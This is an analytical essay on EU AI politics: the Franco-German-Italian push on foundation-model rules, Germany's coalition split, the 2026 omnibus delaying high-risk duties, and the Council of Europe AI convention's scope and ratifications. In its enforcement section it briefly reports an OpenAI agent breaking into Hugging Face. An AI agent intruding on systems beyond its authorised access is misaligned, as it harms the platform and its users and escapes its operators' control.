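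The Parliament therefore won on whether the law would bind developers of models, and on the two tiers. It also got the threshold into the Act, whereas Spain's draft would have given the Commission 18 months to define the most powerful models. The three governments did better on how much the law would require and when. The final text dropped the general duty to account for risks to health, rights and democracy for models in the lower tier. It replaced the audits in Spain's draft with a duty on providers to evaluate their own models. It also delayed penalties by a year, which resembles the observation period in the paper, except that the fines then become available whether or not anybody has broken the rules.

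The threshold may have mattered most. At the time, officials believed that only GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini exceeded it, so the upper tier covered American companies but not Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Below the threshold, developers who release their models openly are also exempt from the documentation duties. This helped Mistral, whose first model anyone could download. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis approved of it too.

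On 13 December, Franziska Brantner, a Green junior minister in the Economics Ministry, told the Bundestag's digital committee that the three-state paper had made a very noticeable difference, according to the minutes (*Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung*, 2023). She added that Germany had never wanted to keep models out of the law and had only wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones. This contradicted the November paper, in which the three governments asked for a code for every foundation model and rejected tiers. Reinhard Brandl, a Christian Democrat, told her that most of the paper had not made it into the deal. Both had a point about the paper's influence. The Act is much lighter than the Parliament's version of June 2023, but only somewhat lighter than Spain's draft of 5 November, which the three governments had set out to stop.

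### The split in Berlin

The German government had written the November paper together but was divided over the deal. The Green-led Economics Ministry and the Justice Ministry shared the lead on the Act, and both spoke well of the outcome at the December hearing. Wissing, of the FDP, told the same committee that afternoon that Europe should not become the most tightly regulated market and that he would look closely at the written text. Brandl remarked that the lead ministries had just discussed the Act without mentioning Wissing's ministry.

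The FDP was not united either. The justice minister, Marco Buschmann, was also a member, and his official Klaus Meyer-Cabri told the committee that the restrictions on facial recognition had come close to what Germany wanted.

Supporters and critics of the FDP disagreed about what it was objecting to. Brussels Signal's *Germany endorses AI Act but not all think it’s so smart* (2024) reported that the party had blocked approval on civil liberties grounds. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found no evidence in *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024) that Germany had fought for a ban on biometric surveillance, and cited leaked documents suggesting that its concern was the rules on models. Meyer-Cabri had told the Bundestag that Germany had always supported a ban on live facial recognition, had put this on record and had found no majority in the Council. But Wissing's words favour EDRi's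 reading. When he gave way, he did not mention surveillance and said he had "campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules", according to Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024).

Belgium took over the Council presidency in January and presented the final text on 24 January. Bertuzzi (2024) writes that Belgium treated the deal as take-it-or-leave-it, partly to limit last-minute lobbying, and refused French requests to delay the vote. France meanwhile tried to gather enough opponents to win changes or defeat the deal. According to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024), the German Chancellery stepped in when the country's ministries still had no common position. On 30 January Wissing dropped his objections, and the lead ministries announced that Germany would vote yes.

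### Why France needed Germany

To block the Act, its opponents needed at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) puts the 2024 shares at 18.72% for Germany, 15.11% for France, 13.25% for Italy, 2.02% for Austria and 1.21% for Slovakia. The 2023 shares, which applied when the three governments circulated their paper, differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

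| States withholding support | Share of population | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.08% | Act passes: only three states |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 49.10% | Act fails |
| Germany, France, Austria, Slovakia | 37.06% | Act fails |
| Germany, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 35.20% | Act fails |
| France, Italy, Austria | 30.38% | Act passes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 31.59% | Act passes |

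Finding the fourth state needed for a blocking minority was the easy part. According to press reports in January, Austria had reservations alongside France, Germany and Italy, and the law firm Pinsent Masons relayed a report that Austria also favoured lighter rules on models. Slovakia had doubts and put a statement on record when it voted. Germany and these two small states could have formed a blocking minority with either France or Italy.

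Without Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Slovakia were 3.41 percentage points short of the population share needed to block the act. They would have needed another large state, such as Poland (8.37%), or several smaller ones, and none of these potential partners was publicly seeking to withdraw its support.

A German abstention would have been enough, and under the usual coalition practice, Wissing could have secured one without the agreement of the SPD or the Greens.

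### The vote of 2 February and the reasons for it

The ambassadors in Coreper approved the Act unanimously. Bertuzzi reports that France voted yes "with strict conditions". It wanted the rules applied without holding back competitive European models or exposing trade secrets, and the threshold for systemic risk kept under review. Slovakia and Austria attached statements, Austria's mainly about data protection and police use of biometrics.

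France said it had won concessions. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, it obtained a regular update of the threshold, a mention of business secrecy in a recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but creates no duties), and a promise that later Commission rules would take such secrecy into account. France's economy ministry said "we have been heard", but a source told the agency that the text had hardly changed. In December, Brantner had already described a procedure for adjusting the threshold, so France secured at most a commitment to use it regularly. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) adds that the governments gave the Commission several extra tasks, at the particular request of Germany and France.

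Wissing's gains were even smaller. He claimed improvements for small and medium-sized companies, according to Mangin's *Artificial intelligence*. His spokesman said the ministry had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices, IAPP reported, citing Politico. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 lists medical devices among the products whose AI components can count as high-risk. Such small concessions could let a minister or a government save face, but they are unlikely to have been the reason for giving way.

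Voting arithmetic better explains why France and Italy voted yes. Once Germany announced that it would support the Act, they could no longer stop it, and voting no or abstaining would only have annoyed the Parliament and the Commission, whose help they needed on implementation. Italy also held the G7 presidency in 2024, with AI high on the agenda, and Bertuzzi reports that it preferred to avoid a public row. The French government was also divided. The culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for the police, so only the economy ministry had much reason to keep opposing the Act.

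But the vote count can't explain Germany's decision, because the count depended on Germany. Bertuzzi attributes the decision to Wissing's isolation among the coalition partners. This is true, and the Chancellery's intervention supports it, but it is incomplete, because isolation did not change the FDP's position in other cases. Within days, the party opposed the same partners and kept Germany from supporting the supply chain directive.

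The consequences of losing the AI Act probably set it apart. The Parliament's last session before the June elections was in April, and Meyer-Cabri had warned the Bundestag that a text which missed it would have to wait for the next term. The industry the FDP said it was protecting did not want that delay. KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of about 450 German AI companies, criticised the Act's definition of AI but called rejecting the law risky, since months of uncertainty might do more harm. EDRi thought the Act far too soft on surveillance but also wanted it to pass, because it expected a more right-wing Parliament to produce something weaker. Wissing had said before the December trilogue that failure would not be so dramatic, but by late January hardly anyone with an interest in the law agreed with him.

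This account relies on reporters' sources and public statements, and the cabinet's own papers might show otherwise. Still, the order of events suggests that domestic pressure and the fear of causing the Act to fail influenced Germany, and that Germany's decision then influenced France and Italy.

The three governments gained far more in November than in January. In November the text was still open, Spain needed a mandate, and Germany had a common position. In January the operative articles were closed, and Germany had no position until three days before the vote. This supports the prediction that divided governments speak late and lose influence, but the lateness and the division occurred together, so the case cannot show which one caused the loss of influence. Wissing's late demand on combustion engines had succeeded, but the Commission could meet it without reopening the law, whereas changing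 the rules for models would have required returning to the Parliament.

The Council formally adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, again unanimously, as JURIST's *EU officially approves world’s first landmark AI legislation* (2024) reported.

### The model rules since August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The accompanying code of practice had appeared a few weeks earlier, after independent experts spent months drafting it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all providers, and a third, on safety and security, covers those in the upper tier. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance another way. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Corporate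 Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which had tracked the lobbying in 2023, thought the same thing had happened with the code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* describes their report, which accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken it.

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone. Its AI Office instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, asking how they assessed and reduced systemic risks. The Commission describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue after it gained full powers. The three governments had asked for roughly this kind of supervision in their paper, although under the Act the duties were already law.

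The Commission's powers to enforce the model rules took effect on 2 August 2026, as the original Act had specified. The revision of 2025 and 2026 did not postpone them. The Commission can now demand documents, gain access to models to evaluate them, order providers to reduce risks and impose the fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The powers took effect days after an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

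According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents on 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Under the scheme that France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023, the Commission would first have had to record repeated breaches of a code and then work out the sanctions.

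## The 2025 to 2026 revision of the EU AI Act

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule on 2 August 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems, which make up the bulk of the AI Act, did not start that day as planned. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing them and loosening other parts of the law. Officials call the bill the Digital Omnibus on AI, since an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

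### Who asked for a delay

In September 2025, more governments favoured pausing the AI Act than opposed it, according to *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia were against a pause, and Germany, France and Italy had not committed. Denmark, which held the Council presidency, wanted more than a pause, and its officials pressed for a review of the EU's digital laws to decide which parts to keep, revise or repeal (Tech Policy Press, *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shakeup*). In a non-paper to Brussels, Germany warned against any fundamental change to the Act's structure or aims.

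By late October the German government had agreed on a list of demands after weeks of negotiation between its ministries (heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*). It asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules and the removal of the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some companies must carry out before using a high-risk system. It also wanted to extend an exemption for firms with fewer than ten employees to firms with up to 249, which make up 99% of EU companies. It asked the EU to rely less on computing power when deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

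Germany sent this list about a month before the Commission published its proposal, a stage at which it has usually had nothing to submit. In November the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and his French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, publicly backed a delay, according to a report carried by Youboox.

### The proposal and the Council's position

The Commission published its bill on 19 November 2025. The bill would delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, with the start date depending on when the Commission confirmed that the necessary technical standards and tools were available (SCL, *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, 2026). It would also extend some exemptions for small firms to slightly larger ones.

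Several governments thought a date the Commission could trigger would leave companies unsure when the rules would apply. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* reports that Greece wanted December 2027 for all high-risk systems, the Czech Republic suggested August 2028, and Austria asked for a fixed timetable. Bulgaria, Germany, Denmark and Finland preferred to keep the "original timetable", which probably means the Commission's version, since Germany had already asked for a delay. In February 2026 ten governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, called for more realistic deadlines and for clarity on how the Act overlaps with machinery law (Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*). Spain had opposed a pause five months earlier.

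On 13 March the Council settled on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, the latest dates the Commission's version would have allowed. Companies gained certainty, but the rules could no longer start early if the standards were ready in time. The Parliament adopted the same dates on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to longform.social, so the two institutions agreed on the delay before their talks had properly begun.

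### The fight over industrial AI

They disagreed about AI in industrial products. Annex I of the Act lists the EU's product safety laws in two parts. If a product covered by a law in Part A, such as a machine, toy or medical device, contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer must comply with both that law and the AI Act. For products in Part B, such as cars and aircraft, the Act applies only indirectly, because the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it next revises the rules for that sector.

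The Parliament wanted to move product laws from Part A to Part B, a change German industry had campaigned for. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from ZVEI, the electrical and digital industry association, counts 13 laws in Part A and treats those on machinery, radio equipment and medical devices as the most important.

Chancellor Merz took the Parliament's side. On 19 April, at the Hannover trade fair, he called for more regulatory freedom for industrial AI than for consumer uses (Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026)), and promised German executives that he would try to exempt industrial AI from the Act where possible. But on 23 April Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. Talks on 28 April broke down after 12 hours (Reuters' *EU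 countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026)). heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* attributes much of the deadlock to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group to which Merz's CDU belongs, which wanted most industrial AI out of the Act.

The negotiators reached a deal shortly after 4 a.m. on 7 May. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery where it overlaps with the machinery rules, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission's bill would have amended only the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety law, but the final one also amends the Machinery Regulation. Toys, medical devices and radio equipment stayed in Part A. The Commission must decide by August 2027 whether to limit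 some of the Act's requirements for these products on the grounds that product law already protects people at least as well.

The deal also tightened parts of the Commission's bill. It restored a duty to register certain systems in an EU database, which the Commission had wanted to drop. It shortened the grace period for labelling AI-generated content from six months to four. It also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or material depicting child abuse, after a scandal over such images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

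### The recorded votes

The ambassadors confirmed the compromise in May. On 16 June the Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 62 of the 75 voting members of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists abstained, as did all 22 from the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations. According to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, both groups thought the text did not simplify enough. Most of the Left voted against it because they saw no need to reopen the Act. Of the 73 French members, 57 abstained, while 66 of the 90 Germans voted in favour. At this stage a text needs only more votes for than against, so the abstentions did not affect the result.

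The Council adopted the law on 29 June without a debate, at a meeting of employment and health ministers. According to the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026), no state voted against it or abstained. States did dissent on other laws that day. Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden voted against a law to strengthen farmers in the food supply chain, and Denmark, Estonia and Germany abstained. Germany's abstention was at least the third by Merz's government. Germany attached a statement objecting to the extra bureaucracy, so it may have abstained because of an agreed objection rather than a dispute between ministries.

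Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia, which had opposed a pause in September, voted for the omnibus. Belgium and Greece did too, but both recorded their regret at the delay in labelling, and Belgium made its support conditional on the ban on sexual images. The Commission complained about its own deadlines and doubted that it could produce reliable guidelines on how the Act and the product laws fit together by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for products start.

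### United, and in favour of lighter rules

The omnibus is evidence that a more united Germany would not necessarily support stricter EU rules. When the FDP withheld German support from EU laws in 2023 and 2024, it was the source of both the division in Berlin and the opposition to regulation, so the effects of the two were hard to separate. Merz's coalition agreed early that the EU should regulate less. Unity makes it easier for Germany to use its weight in the Council, but whether it pushes for more or less regulation depends on the parties in government.

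The coalition was also less united than its October paper suggested. On 21 April the digital ministry stated the official position in a letter to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states (Bundesregierung (2026)). The government wanted to end double regulation of industry, let manufacturers use the conformity checks they already undergo, and delete the fundamental rights assessment, all without lowering the Act's level of protection. It did not ask for industrial AI to be removed from the Act, although Merz had promised two days earlier to seek this. Social Democrats then wrote to German members of the European Parliament urging them to oppose exemptions for particular sectors (CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*), so the chancellor and his coalition partner were in effect lobbying the same people in opposite directions.

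This time the split did not leave the ambassador without a position. On 13 May, Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that Germany had hoped for more but would approve the deal. The coordination reforms in Berlin may have helped, but Germany also had a stronger reason to vote yes than in January 2024. An abstention then would have killed a new law, while in 2026 it would have helped to keep a stricter one. If the omnibus had failed, the high-risk rules would have started on 2 August, with the standards still missing. Germany wanted looser rules, so it had nothing to gain by abstaining, even if it found the omnibus too timid.

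Germany probably made little difference to the delay. Most governments were leaning towards one while Germany was still undecided, and the Commission proposed up to 16 months, whereas Germany had asked for 12. American pressure to ease the EU's digital rules and complaints from industry also encouraged a delay.

Germany's influence on the exemption for machinery is harder to judge. The Parliament had adopted its broader demand more than three weeks before Merz spoke in Hannover, and the Council rejected it days after his speech. Siemens and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML had both called for machinery to leave the Act, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. The EPP's willingness to let the April talks fail seems to have moved the Council. Merz's backing must have made it easier for the EPP to hold out, so he may have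 had more influence through his party in the Parliament than through his government in the Council. Nobody has published the positions that governments took in the last nights of the talks, so this remains a guess. If Germany did change the text, it made the rules lighter and got the exemption for one of the three product laws that ZVEI cared about most.

### Missing standards and weaker protection

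The best argument for the delay was that companies had no agreed way to comply. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the law, but the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were not expected to finish the full set before December 2026, four months after the rules were due to start. The missing standards are a good reason to wait, but they do not justify exempting anyone, and the exemption does not solve the problem for machine builders. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them that until harmonised standards appear, they must still assess risks against the current state of the art.

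Supporters argued for the exemption on grounds of cost. ZVEI, citing 48 industry associations, said companies faced two certifications for the same product and wanted one procedure with the same level of protection. Ministers also cited competitiveness. Le Hénanff said Europe could not risk slowing its companies down while the United States and China led. Wildberger preferred to let companies build products first and then check closely whether they were safe. These claims are hard to test because the high-risk rules had never applied to anyone, so every estimate of their cost was a forecast.

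BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said the deal took critical systems out of the rules and let the Commission weaken more of the rules later. Whether BEUC is right about machinery depends on how many of the Act's requirements the Commission copies into the Machinery Regulation. If it copies none, a worker standing next to an AI-controlled press loses the protection the Act would have brought.

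Critics also expected more legal uncertainty, which the omnibus was supposed to reduce. In an open letter of March 2026, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung*, German organisations warned that splitting the rules by sector would fragment the law and cost companies more in the long run. Some of the exemption's strongest supporters had a similar worry. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, insisted on moving machinery to Part B, but said that if lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, it would rather keep the original Act than get a halfway solution. The trade group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change for machinery but pointed out that makers of medical devices, 95% of them small firms or start-ups, would still face both sets of rules.

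### What applies in December 2026

The latest changes took effect on 2 December 2026, with the new bans and the end of the grace period for labelling.

| Rule | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, applies |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, applies |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, applies |
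| The same labels, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026, applies |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026, applies |
| Regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes) in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, e.g. in hiring, education, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
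| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Machinery Regulation instead, where the rules overlap |

The later dates may also change. The Commission is planning a wider review of the EU's digital laws, the Digital Fitness Check. Merz said after a meeting of EU leaders that there was a general mandate for another omnibus on AI, and that it would take up many of industry's proposals (osna.fm's *German Chancellor Merz Calls for Full Overhaul of EU AI Rules*).

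## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

While the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act in Brussels, the Commission was also negotiating a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, and its 46 members include all 27 EU countries as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. One of its committees drafted the treaty between June 2022 and March 2024, according to EU Monitor, and Agence Europe reported that foreign ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. It is called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and is the first binding international treaty on AI.

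The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the negotiations as observers. They had no vote, but they could refuse to sign, and a treaty without the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, would have had little reach.

States that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and protect democratic processes and the courts from its misuse. They must also apply principles such as transparency and accountability, set up an independent body to oversee compliance, and report to the other parties within two years of joining. Each state chooses how to meet these duties. The convention creates no court and imposes no fines, and Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation. The duties are so general that their effect depends largely on whose AI they cover.

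### How the scope changed

The committee's chair prepared an early text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The table compares its rules on scope with Article 3 of the final convention (Council of Europe, 2024).

| Subject | Draft of January 2023 | Adopted Article 3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Same coverage for public and private actors | Parties apply the convention to public authorities and their contractors; for other companies they "address risks and impacts" and choose how | A government can keep most companies outside the treaty's principles if it takes other measures |
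| National security | No exemption | Parties need not cover activities "related to the protection of" national security interests | A security service's AI can fall outside the treaty |
| Defence | Excludes systems used for purposes related to national defence | Excludes all "matters relating to national defence" | The exclusion no longer depends on what a system is used for |
| Research | No exemption; covers design and development | Excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights | States need not regulate a model while a company is still building it |

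The early draft put weaker obligations on companies than its scope article suggests. It covered private providers of essential services such as health care, housing and finance, but their AI had to comply with domestic and international law only "insofar as" that law already obliged them to respect human rights. A state that required little of its companies would therefore have had little to enforce. The draft's general principles on equality, privacy, liability and safety did apply to all AI systems, and these were what companies stood to avoid.

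### The bargain over companies

*EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, a Euractiv article from June 2023, described an American-led push to exclude private companies from the convention. A month later, the chair's next text, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered any AI system that could interfere with human rights and no longer mentioned public or private actors.

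In December, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft of the convention with three rival versions of the scope article, without naming their sponsors. Option A applied the same rule to everybody. Option B applied the convention to public authorities and asked parties to take "appropriate steps" on private companies. Option C covered everybody but let parties deal with the risks from companies "progressively".

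The American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover a country's companies only if its government opted to include them. The Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted to cover companies by default, as National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* recounts. The Commission later offered an opt-out that would have let governments exempt companies from some of the obligations for a limited time.

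If a government does nothing, its companies stay outside the treaty under an opt-in model and are covered under an opt-out model. A government whose ministries or coalition parties cannot agree therefore ends up with the default, much as the voting rule in Brussels determines the effect of an abstention.

According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. Of the five, only the UK is a full member of the Council of Europe. A committee meeting in early 2024 ended without a decision, and the talks went into a final round in March.

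The American government also faced pressure at home. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose an exemption for companies. Three technology industry groups replied with a letter urging him not to support binding duties for the private sector and warning against giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body (SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*). In Canada, civil society groups and AI experts asked their government to reject any exemption (CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs*).

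Under the compromise, every party must address the risks from private companies' AI, but there is no default way to do so. Each party must declare, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* described this as letting states "pick and choose".

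The adopted article resembles Option B more than the other two. The Commission won a requirement that every party address companies in some way and state its choice publicly. But the convention does not define "appropriate", and no court can rule on whether a government's measures are good enough. The other parties, meeting in a Conference of the Parties, can only make recommendations. In substance, the result is closer to what Washington had asked for.

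### National security and defence

The exemption for national security grew with each draft. The January 2023 draft excluded defence but had no exemption for national security. The July draft removed the defence exclusion but let states restrict the treaty's principles on grounds that included security and defence, as far as their existing laws and treaties allowed. By December the committee had four versions of a national security clause, plus a proposal to exclude defence again.

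The adopted clause follows the first of the December versions, with three changes of wording that all widen it:

- The December text exempted AI that protected "essential" national security interests. The final text covers any national security interests.
- In December the AI had to serve "to protect" those interests. Now it is enough for an activity to be "related to" their protection.
- The December exemption applied "if" a state acted consistently with international law, including human rights law. It now applies "with the understanding that" the state does so.

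The third change may matter most. If an intelligence agency used facial recognition in a way that broke human rights law, it would lose the exemption under the December wording, and the convention's rules on oversight and remedies would apply. Under the final wording, its government could argue that the exemption still holds and that other treaties cover the breach. No government has yet had to defend that interpretation, and a stricter one is possible.

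This exemption reflected European as well as American preferences. The Commission wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which excludes systems used only for national security. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the carve-outs for security, defence and law enforcement to that aim, although the adopted scope article has no exemption for law enforcement. The EU's member states also regard national security as their own responsibility. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic therefore favoured a broad clause, and the civil society groups that might have argued for a narrow one were not present at the negotiations.

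### Objections to the text

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, called the convention a "missed opportunity to lay down a strong and effective legal framework", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. It objected that limiting the treaty to public bodies contradicted the treaty's stated purpose of applying across all sectors. The EDPS made this criticism even though it had sat in the EU's delegation, as the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) records. The final article on scope is somewhat better than one covering only public bodies, since it requires parties to do something about companies.

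Digital Watch reported other critics' view that the treaty would lose credibility if it did not cover the private sector, where most AI research and development takes place. Digital Watch also judged that the text had been diluted so often that it was becoming more like a declaration than a binding agreement.

The procedure also drew complaints. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reported that the committee had shut civil society organisations out of the drafting at the request of the United States. Statewatch also published the first draft with governments' comments. Global Partners Digital, a rights group with observer status on the committee, had to base its commentary on public documents. In April 2023, in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023), the group had still hoped that the treaty could radically improve the protection of human rights.

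Hoxtell (2025) argues in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the convention's general, technology-neutral principles make it robust, but that its exemptions for national security and most private sector activities will probably limit its effect.

The usual defence of the looser text is that a stricter one would have lost key states. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* noted during the last round of talks that the treaty would have less power and reach without American, Canadian and Japanese signatures. Some European governments also urged flexibility so that more countries would join, according to *Softening Stance*, which draws on Euractiv's reporting.

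### Signatures and ratifications

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only one had ratified it and so committed itself to the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Signatory | Signed | Ratified | Declared choice on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
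| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
| Israel | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
| Canada | 11 February 2025 | No | None |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | No | None |
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Applies the principles, through the AI Act |
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | No | Applies the principles |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | No | Other appropriate measures |
| 13 other states | 2024 to 2026 | No | None |

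All five governments that had threatened to stay out signed, which fits the prediction that shallower texts gain signatures. However, more than two years after the convention opened for signature, none of the five had ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, four months before Donald Trump returned to office. It has not withdrawn its signature, but it has neither ratified the convention nor declared how it would treat its companies. China, the other leading AI power, has not signed. It took no part in the drafting, so it could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

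The five may still ratify. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime opened for signature in 2001, and the United States did not ratify it until 2006. But the concessions have had no legal effect so far. Only the EU has ratified, and it wanted the stricter text and would presumably have ratified that too. If the United States never ratifies, the Europeans will have given up uniform coverage of companies in exchange for only a US signature.

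The treaty also requires little change from the EU. The Council of the EU's decision to join specifies that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other existing EU law. Eight days before the EU ratified, its negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, so the EU is relying on a law that is not fully in operation. Signatories with no AI law of their own, such as the smaller states of south-eastern Europe, would have to change more if they ratified.

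The convention is not yet in force. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would count only towards the five. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Switzerland is one candidate, and a conference in Zurich in September discussed its path to ratification (Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026)).

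### One negotiator for 27 governments

The Commission negotiated on behalf of the EU's 27 member states, although all of them are also members of the Council of Europe. This gave them a single position in a dispute that might otherwise have split them. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, France, Germany and Italy were trying to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the AI Act, while the Commission insisted in Strasbourg that a treaty cover companies. The governments that urged flexibility could press the Commission, but Washington had no reason to bargain with each of them separately.

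The arrangement also removed national ratification, the stage at which treaties often fail. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the governments concluded that the convention overlapped so much with EU law that only the EU could join it. A coalition dispute in Berlin could have led Germany to abstain in the Council, where a qualified majority was enough, but it could not have kept Germany out of a treaty that the rest of the EU had joined. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

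However, having the EU join as a single party makes it harder to bring the convention into force. The three required ratifications from member states now have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. Had EU countries joined individually, any three of them could have met this requirement.

National governments also kept some control. The Council of the EU told the Commission not to discuss national security at the Conference of the Parties, and each member state may send a representative with the EU's delegation. The decision also requires a fresh assessment of the division of powers in future AI agreements, so the governments have not accepted this treaty as a precedent.

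It is not settled how many votes the EU will have at the Conference of the Parties. The Council of the EU wants 27, one for each member state. If the EU and four other parties brought the convention into force, the EU would then hold 27 of the 31 votes. If every current signatory ratified, it would still have a majority, with 27 of 47. The parties must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any one of them can refuse the EU 27 votes. If one does, the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the EU, and each government that wanted to join would then have to get the treaty approved at home.

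## The G7 Hiroshima process

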